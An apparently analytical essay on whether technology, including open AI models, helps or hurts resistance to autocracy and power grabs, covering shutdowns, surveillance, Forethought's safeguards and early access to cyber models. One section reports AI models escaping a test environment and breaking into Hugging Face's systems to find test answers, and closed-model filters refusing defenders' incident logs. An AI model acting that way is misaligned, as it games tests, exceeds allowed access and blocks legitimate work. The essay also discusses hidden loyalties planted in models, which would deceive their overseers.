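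Iran has gone further than most governments in shutting down the internet. In November 2019 it cut off nearly the whole country for about a week, while its forces killed hundreds of people protesting against fuel prices. On 8 January 2026, the authorities again cut almost all internet access as protests that had begun over the collapsing currency were spreading. Some Iranians sent out videos through smuggled Starlink satellite terminals, which the authorities tried to jam. The government acknowledged more than 3,000 deaths that month, and human rights groups counted many more. Iran has spent years building a national network that can keep domestic services such as banking running when the country is cut off from the global internet, which makes a shutdown less damaging to the regime.

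It is unclear how much shutdowns contribute to ending protests. Navid Hassanpour argued that Egypt's shutdown made matters worse for Mubarak, because people who could no longer follow events from home went out to look, and crowds formed in many neighbourhoods instead of one square. Jan Rydzak found that violent protests tended to replace peaceful ones during shutdowns in India. In Iran, the shootings and the shutdowns happened at the same time, so nobody can separate their effects.

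*AI-tocracy*, a 2023 paper by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, studied facial recognition in China by matching almost three million government contracts to news reports of more than 9,000 episodes of unrest. Local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest in their area. The paper also used data on weather, which affects how likely people are to protest. Weather that favored protest led to less unrest in places that had already bought a lot of the technology than it did elsewhere.

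Companies that won the contracts also went on to develop more software, including products for ordinary customers. Spending on repression therefore funded innovation, which made further repression cheaper. The evidence is limited because news reports miss much unrest in a censored country, and places that bought cameras may also have hired more police. But it is the best quantitative evidence that AI can strengthen a ruler who already controls the state, and it predates language models that could analyze what people under surveillance write.

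### Why mass campaigns now fail more often

Campaigns against governments have become less successful as phones and social networks have spread, which suggests that new tools do not simply favour the opposition. Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist at Harvard, collected data on 628 mass campaigns from 1900 to 2019 that tried to overthrow a government or win independence, 325 of them mainly nonviolent. In a 2020 article, *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth reported that about 65% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in the 1990s, but less than 34% after 2010. Only 8% of violent campaigns succeeded after 2010.

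Chenoweth suggests several reasons. Recent campaigns have been smaller, with peak participation averaging 1.3% of the population since 2010, compared with 2.7% in the 1990s. They rely more on marches and less on strikes, which put more pressure on a government. Digital organising makes it easy to assemble a crowd but also easy for the police to watch it, and governments learn from one another. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argues that organisers who had to spend months preparing a march built up leaders, trust and ways of making decisions. A movement that fills a square within days may have none of these when the government offers talks or starts making arrests.

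A falling success rate could also be partly an illusion. If phones make protests easier to start, more weak movements will start them, and the average will fall even if each movement's chances are unchanged. This is the reverse of the argument that the success rate of coups reflects how cautious the plotters are. Some recent campaigns may also succeed later, as Solidarity did. Chenoweth's figures are still strong evidence against the idea that technology has given challengers a lasting advantage, but they do not prove that it has hurt them.

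### When late tools helped

Existing organisation is the explanation with the most support across the cases. Iran had its mosques, Poland had a banned union and its printers, and East Germany had personal ties and local opposition groups. The tapes and newspapers would have been much less useful to isolated listeners and readers, who would have known that others were unhappy but not what to do next.

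Divisions at the top mattered too, because in every successful case somebody with force or authority stopped defending the regime. Iran's generals declared themselves neutral in 1979, and Poland's communists could no longer count on Soviet support. But in January 2026, Iran's security forces kept obeying orders. Technology can encourage such a split by showing officers and officials how unpopular the ruler has become, but none of the studies here measures this effect.

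People also have to want what the tool provides. African phone users protested more only in bad economic times, Russians protested after a stolen election, and Beijing students hardly looked at what their tool offered until somebody paid them to. An economic crisis or a rigged vote can create that demand within days, and the Beijing experiment suggests that encouragement over time can create some of it beforehand.

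This list is biased toward successes, however. Historians write about the cassettes of 1978 because the Shah fell, and few people study the tapes, leaflets and websites of movements that disappeared. Including those movements would probably make technology that arrives late look less useful. The East German studies also suggest that some movements succeeded without the technology making a difference.

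### How far the comparison with AI models holds

Open models, like cassettes, have the advantage that nobody can recall a copy. VK lacked this protection. Durov said that in December 2011 he refused a demand from the security services to close opposition groups on VK. He sold his shares in 2014 and left Russia, and the company passed to owners on better terms with the Kremlin. A downloaded model has no owner who can give in to such pressure, and it keeps working when the government cuts off the internet.

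People can also distribute large files without a network. In Cuba, couriers sell *El Paquete Semanal*, a weekly package of about a terabyte of films, series and apps on hard drives. A similar trade could carry even very large open models such as Kimi K3, though the Cuban sellers mostly leave out politics to avoid trouble, and their customers mostly want entertainment.

If East Germans used foreign television mainly to relax, people under a future autocracy might use an open model mainly for homework, medical advice and company, which could make life under the regime more bearable. The model would still be available when a crisis came, but by then people might be somewhat more content with the regime.

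The comparison is weakest on hardware. A cassette player cost little and a duplicator could fit in a flat, whereas the largest open models need specialised chips. A resistance group could hide an ordinary computer running a smaller, weaker model, but could hardly hide a data centre. If the group rented machines inside the country, the government could threaten the host, and if it rented them abroad, an internet shutdown would cut off access. Poland's underground printers faced a milder version of this problem because the state controlled the paper supply.

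Newspapers kept Solidarity's members informed, but the union had lost many of its staff to internment. An AI model could do some of the work of missing staff, such as translating documents, checking a leaked budget, drafting legal complaints or teaching a newcomer to keep accounts. It might therefore help a weakened organisation more than a cassette, which only carries messages. The benefit depends on an organisation still existing, and no study has yet measured it.

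A model helps less with coordination, which Enikolopov and colleagues think was the main way VK increased protests and which explained about half of the phones' effect in Africa. A protester wants to know whether others will turn up. She can find out from a phone call or a post, but not from a model running on her own computer, which has no information about her neighbours' plans. She would still need a network, which the government could still cut.

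The rulers can use the same models, usually on far more chips. The Shah's police gained nothing by copying Khomeini's tapes, but a police force could use an open model to read messages and match them to faces. An older model may still be good enough for a movement that has to wait years for a chance to act, unless its members rely on it to hide from investigators with newer models.

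## What would have to be in place before a power grab?

A court, parliament or newspaper that wanted to use AI against a power grab would need five things in advance: a stored model, machines that the plotters can't switch off, staff who can run them, legal authority to use the results, and practice. An open model supplies only the first. Anthropic and OpenAI give selected defenders early access to stronger closed models, but they designed those schemes to protect software. Anthropic named no court, legislature or newspaper among its launch partners.

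Prepositioning means giving defenders these things before a power grab begins. The alternative is to wait for the next open model release and start preparing then. Waiting is cheaper, because preparation costs money every year and most countries face no power grab in most years. But a later release brings only better weights, which would have removed few of the delays in the US House of Representatives.

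### The five parts

Storing the weights is the easy part, since even Kimi K3's files fit on one external hard drive. The holder can also check that nobody has altered the copy. A hash function turns a file into a short code that changes if even one digit of the file changes, so the holder can compare today's code with one from the day of the download. Forethought's researchers recommend that AI companies do the same and keep the codes in several safe places. The check would not detect a flaw that the developer trained into the model before release.

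The machines are harder to arrange, because their independence depends on who controls the building. In many countries the justice ministry runs the courts' computer systems, so a minister could cut off a judge's model without changing any law. A court might avoid this by keeping a smaller machine of its own. A commenter on Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its report on the July attack, claimed that GLM-5.2 runs on four Nvidia Spark desktop computers, though nobody there confirmed it.

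The staff have to install the model, test it and keep intruders out, and they need to know which decree or contract deserves attention. They also need legal authority to put confidential papers into the model and to act on the results. An audit office that finds a forged contract, for example, needs the right to publish the finding or send it to a prosecutor. An open model makes it easier to get permission to use confidential papers, because they stay on the office's own machines, but it has no effect on permission to act on the results.

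A rehearsal shows whether the parts work together. For example, staff might practice restoring the model from its stored copy on a Sunday, without internet access or the chief engineer's help.

All five parts have to work at once. Suppose each has an 80% chance of working on the night of a power grab (an invented figure) and the chances are independent. The probability that all five work is then 0.8⁵, or 33%. An open model that made the first part certain would raise this to 0.8⁴, or 41%. In reality the parts would probably fail together, since a government can take away a court's machines, staff and training with one vote to cut its budget.

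### Hugging Face in July 2026

Hugging Face had most of these parts when OpenAI's models broke into its internal systems over a weekend in July 2026. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reported that the models had escaped from a test environment and were looking for the answers to their tests. Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion. Staff then had to work out the effects of more than 17,000 recorded actions.

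The filters on leading closed models blocked the records, which contained real attack commands, so staff ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. The model helped them reconstruct the timeline, identify which passwords and keys the attackers had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. The attackers' data and the credentials in it never left the company's systems during the analysis.

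Hugging Face adopted GLM-5.2 less than a month after Z.ai released it. It already had the chips, the engineers and full authority over its own servers. But it had no plan for a refusal, which it admits it had not anticipated. It now advises other defenders to keep a capable model "vetted and ready before an incident".

This is good evidence that a prepared organisation can start using an open model quickly, though it is the company's own account. It is weaker evidence about courts, which have few chips and need others to enforce their decisions, whereas Hugging Face could simply rebuild the affected machines.

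### State records abroad: Estonia and Ukraine

The opposition would need protected public records as well as a stored model. If a new ruler can rewrite the land register or delete court files, the model has little to check his claims against. Estonia and Ukraine have both protected such records against invasion.

Estonia suffered a wave of cyberattacks in 2007, and Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 made the loss of territory seem more likely. In 2014 Estonia and Microsoft tested running the official gazette and the president's website from a commercial cloud. In June 2017 Estonia signed an agreement with Luxembourg to keep copies of ten essential databases in a government data centre there. The databases include the population, land and business registers, the court file system and the gazette. The agreement gives this "data embassy" protections modelled on those of a diplomatic mission,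 so Luxembourg's officials can't enter or search it without Estonia's consent. Estonian officials had been discussing the idea since about 2013, so the legal arrangements took roughly four years.

Ukraine did the same work in a hurry. Its rules had required government agencies to keep their data inside the country. Parliament passed a law on cloud services on 17 February 2022, a week before Russia's full-scale invasion, and a government decree in March let agencies store copies abroad under martial law. On the day of the invasion, Amazon's cloud staff met Ukrainian officials in London, and within two days the company had sent rugged storage boxes to Poland. Amazon later reported moving more than ten petabytes of data. Microsoft, which also hosted government systems, reported that a Russian missile hit a government data centre early in the war. Both companies sell cloud services, so they have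 a commercial interest in these accounts.

Ukraine got its legal authority just in time, and the transfer succeeded because the officials, engineers and foreign companies all wanted it to work. Estonia's officials would presumably cooperate too if a foreign army threatened them. In a self-coup, however, the government that the copies are meant to restrain would hold the keys to them and could order its staff to alter or erase them.

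To prevent this, several bodies would each have to hold an encrypted copy that no single one of them could unlock. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for sharing a key in 1979. Suppose that any two of five bodies should be able to open the records. The key is a secret number *k*. Someone picks a random number *a* and gives body number *x* the value

*k* + *ax*.

If *k* is 7 and *a* is 3, the first body gets 10 and the second gets 13. Together they can see that each step adds 3, so the value at zero is 7, which is the key. The first body alone has only 10, which would fit any key. The real method uses a form of arithmetic that makes every possible key equally likely. A supreme court, an audit office, the largest opposition party, a university and a friendly foreign parliament could each hold a share. A president who captured one of them could not read the records or destroy the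 other copies.

### Forethought's remedies

Forethought's researchers recommend sharing frontier systems with several groups. If a strategic capability is too risky to release to everyone, they would still give it to the AI company's employees and board members, auditors, representatives of all political parties and foreign governments. Employees and auditors should also have the AI that does AI research, so that they can detect any loyalty someone plants in a model. For all their models, including those only insiders use, companies would tell legislators from every major party what the models can do and who is using the computing power.

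Giving an opposition party access to a system on the same day as the company's executives would remove the developers' head start, which open release cannot do. The party would still need staff who could use the system, and the company could withdraw the access.

The researchers also want armies to use AI systems from several independent companies, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's AI can't reach every weapon. Hiring several contractors is not enough if they all rely on the same underlying AI. Open models could create this weakness too, because contractors that adapted the same downloaded weights would all inherit any flaw in them.

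Auditors need more than the finished model to check it for hidden loyalties. Forethought proposes that they see the training data, the code and its history of changes, and ideally logs of what researchers and their AI assistants did. If a company refused outsiders full access, its internal team would examine everything and the outsiders would examine what the company let them see.

Open release solves part of this problem, because anyone can study the weights for as long as they like without the developer's permission, and can test them again when better methods appear. But makers of open-weight models usually keep their training data and code private, so outsiders can't carry out the full audit. An open-weight model is easier to audit than a closed one that outsiders can only prompt, but harder to audit than a closed one whose developer cooperates fully.

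The proposed rules for government use of AI do not require a model. They would bar government AI from serving a party's interests and prevent any individual from directing enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders would pass through several officials or need approval from several senior ones, perhaps with a judicial veto. AI systems would refuse to break the law. The researchers acknowledge that it is unclear how a system should interpret a law when the parties to a dispute make contradictory claims, and that very strict rules would be burdensome and therefore easier to remove.

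Some of these rules would be in contracts, and the researchers argue that governments cannot change a supplier's terms of service on their own. A dispute in 2026 tested that argument. Anthropic wanted to bar the US Defense Department from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon moved to label it a supply-chain risk. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* reports that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreements with xAI, Google and six other companies for its classified systems, but none with Anthropic. In August a federal court in California struck down a related measure as unlawful retaliation, but on 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's label, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic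 expands US government AI deal*.

The government did not rewrite Anthropic's terms, but it could replace Anthropic, and having several other suppliers made that easier. Forethought's advice to buy from many companies can therefore undermine its advice to write limits into contracts, unless the other suppliers insist on the same limits or a law requires them. Open models weaken contractual limits further, because a government that every supplier refused could download a model and run it with no company able to monitor its use.

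### Who gets the strongest cyber models early

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving some defenders strong hacking models before, or instead of, releasing them to everyone. The companies want defenders to find and fix software flaws before attackers have similar tools.

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists 11 launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, in fields such as power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), for most partners,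 a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

Anthropic chooses the partners, but the US executive branch has influenced the choice. The White House opposed an earlier plan to add about 70 companies, citing security and a shortage of computing power (The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, relaying a Bloomberg report). Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional members with the government (Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026)).

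On 12 June, ten days after the expansion, the government went further and barred all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the company's newest models. The order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Two weeks later the government let more than 100 "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June.

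Access has since widened. In August, Anthropic began letting business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 and receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes, but not put questions to the model, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). That suits a bank that wants to repair its software, but it would be of little use to an investigator, who has to keep asking new questions. Organisations that pass a check can use the newer Mythos 5.2 directly, and what they may do with it depends on the tier Anthropic assigns them (The Tech Portal, *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

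OpenAI's Daybreak scheme has two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved users fewer refusals from some general models when they do defensive work. Daybreak Red adds specialised hacking models and is open only to organisations, which need further approval to use the strongest of those models, GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI reviews each request, weighing the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity in general. No contract or purchase guarantees access. In September, OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access and support, with priority for water and electricity systems, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source software (Mboizi, 2026, *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*).

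The head start has been useful to those who got it. Some Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws between April and July. The consultancy Booz Allen said one analyst with Mythos Preview reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team several months. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) notes that the partners counted the flaws themselves and that Anthropic has not published how many were serious or how many have been fixed.

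### Are courts, legislatures or the press included?

American legislators have mostly heard about these models from the companies. In April, OpenAI and Anthropic gave classified briefings to House committee staff (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*, 2026). Anthropic's executives later briefed members of the House Homeland Security Committee on Mythos (Government Executive, *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool*, 2026). Axios reported that in May, 32 House members from both parties asked the White House's national cyber director for wider defensive access to such tools. The executive branch was helping to ration that access at the time.

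Access was also uneven within the executive branch. Axios reported that in April the National Security Agency was using Mythos Preview, but CISA, the agency that helps protect banks and power plants from hackers, did not have it.

Courts and legislatures can buy Anthropic's ordinary models. An agreement of 27 October gives all three branches of the federal government, and state and local governments, a 40% discount on Claude. Since December, security teams in the US public sector that pass Anthropic's checks have also been able to use Mythos 5.2 on Amazon's cloud for government customers. The technical staff of Congress or a federal court might qualify, which would be an improvement on the situation in April.

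Anthropic did not name the organisations it added in June, so a foreign parliament could be among them. The stated criterion makes that unlikely, because few parliaments or courts maintain software whose failure would affect 100 million people. Newspapers are even less likely to qualify. A nonprofit newsroom might get subsidised help from OpenAI to secure its own servers. But Daybreak's users may test only systems they own or have permission to test, so a reporter could not use it to examine a ministry's surveillance software.

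### If the executive captures the preparations

A would-be autocrat who takes over an audit office also takes over its machines, staff and AI model. He can also weaken the office without taking it over. By April 2026 CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, and the president had proposed cutting up to $707 million from its budget. Those cuts show how easily an executive can remove the people who would run an office's tools, though they are not evidence of a power grab.

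Forethought's researchers expect that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards, but they give several reasons for building them anyway. A leader who ends transparency takes information away from other powerful people, who may resist. Cheap safeguards are harder to attack as wasteful. Some leaders may be willing to seize power if it became easy, but not to spend years removing obstacles first. If so, even a safeguard that determined plotters could remove would prevent some attempts. Nobody knows how many leaders are like this, and Viktor Orbán's gradual changes to Hungary's courts and election law suggest that some are not.

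It would help to spread the preparations among bodies whose heads take office at different times and are chosen by different people, and to include some bodies outside the state. Open models suit this well, because a government that seizes one copy leaves the others untouched. Early access to closed models can be cut off for everyone at once. In June, one letter to one company led to two models being disabled for every customer, which could not have happened to GLM-5.2, an open model.

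Early access also exposes users' data to the developer. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the company keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to watch for misuse. A newspaper protecting a source, or a court with sealed evidence, might not accept that, though Anthropic plans a version that stores the data on the customer's own systems. Users also need approval before they can start, so a court that first applies during an emergency will probably be too late.

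### Old models and dangerous ones

A stored model falls further behind the frontier the longer an institution keeps it. If the institution replaces its model every *U* months, takes *A* months to test each new one, and open models trail the frontier by *L* months, its model is *L* + *A* months behind when staff start using it and *L* + *A* + *U* months behind just before they replace it. With a lag of six months, a month of testing and a replacement every year, the model is between seven and 19 months behind. At its usual pace, the frontier advances 22 to 24 points on Epoch AI's index in 19 months, nearly three times the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Replacing the model every three months would cut the maximum to ten months. An institution that updates once a year can therefore fall further behind because of its own schedule than because of the lag between open and closed models.

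Wide access also helps criminals. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks useful for both medicine and weapons, and the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test, according to The Next Web. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks Delangue overstates this and that companies should not openly release dangerous capabilities.

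Their disagreement matters more for releasing new models than for storing old ones. A court that keeps a copy of a model anyone can already download adds almost no danger. Relying on ever stronger open releases adds more, because ransomware gangs can use them too. Sharing closed models with a few vetted institutions is safer in this respect, but the filters that stop criminals can also stop defenders, as Hugging Face found. Some security researchers likewise say Daybreak Blue's limits leave them at a disadvantage against attackers using open models without safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

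### Using open models and early access together

Early access to closed models and the use of open ones each make up for what the other lacks. Early access gives an institution a stronger model for a limited time. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, and by the end of September the open model GLM-5.3 had some of the same abilities. A parliament's security staff could use those months to find flaws in the servers that hold its own model and records. They could then continue the work with an open model, which they would still have if the company or the government withdrew the closed one.

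Preparation also lets an institution adopt each later open release quickly, which makes the release more useful and keeps the stored model from becoming obsolete.

Some of the most important preparation doesn't require an AI model. Finding a hidden loyalty in a model takes training records that only the developer has, and limiting one person's control over military AI takes a law. A parliament with little money should probably start by passing the law and hiring staff. It could add computers and a newer model later, but once a president has dissolved it, it can no longer authorize anyone to use them.
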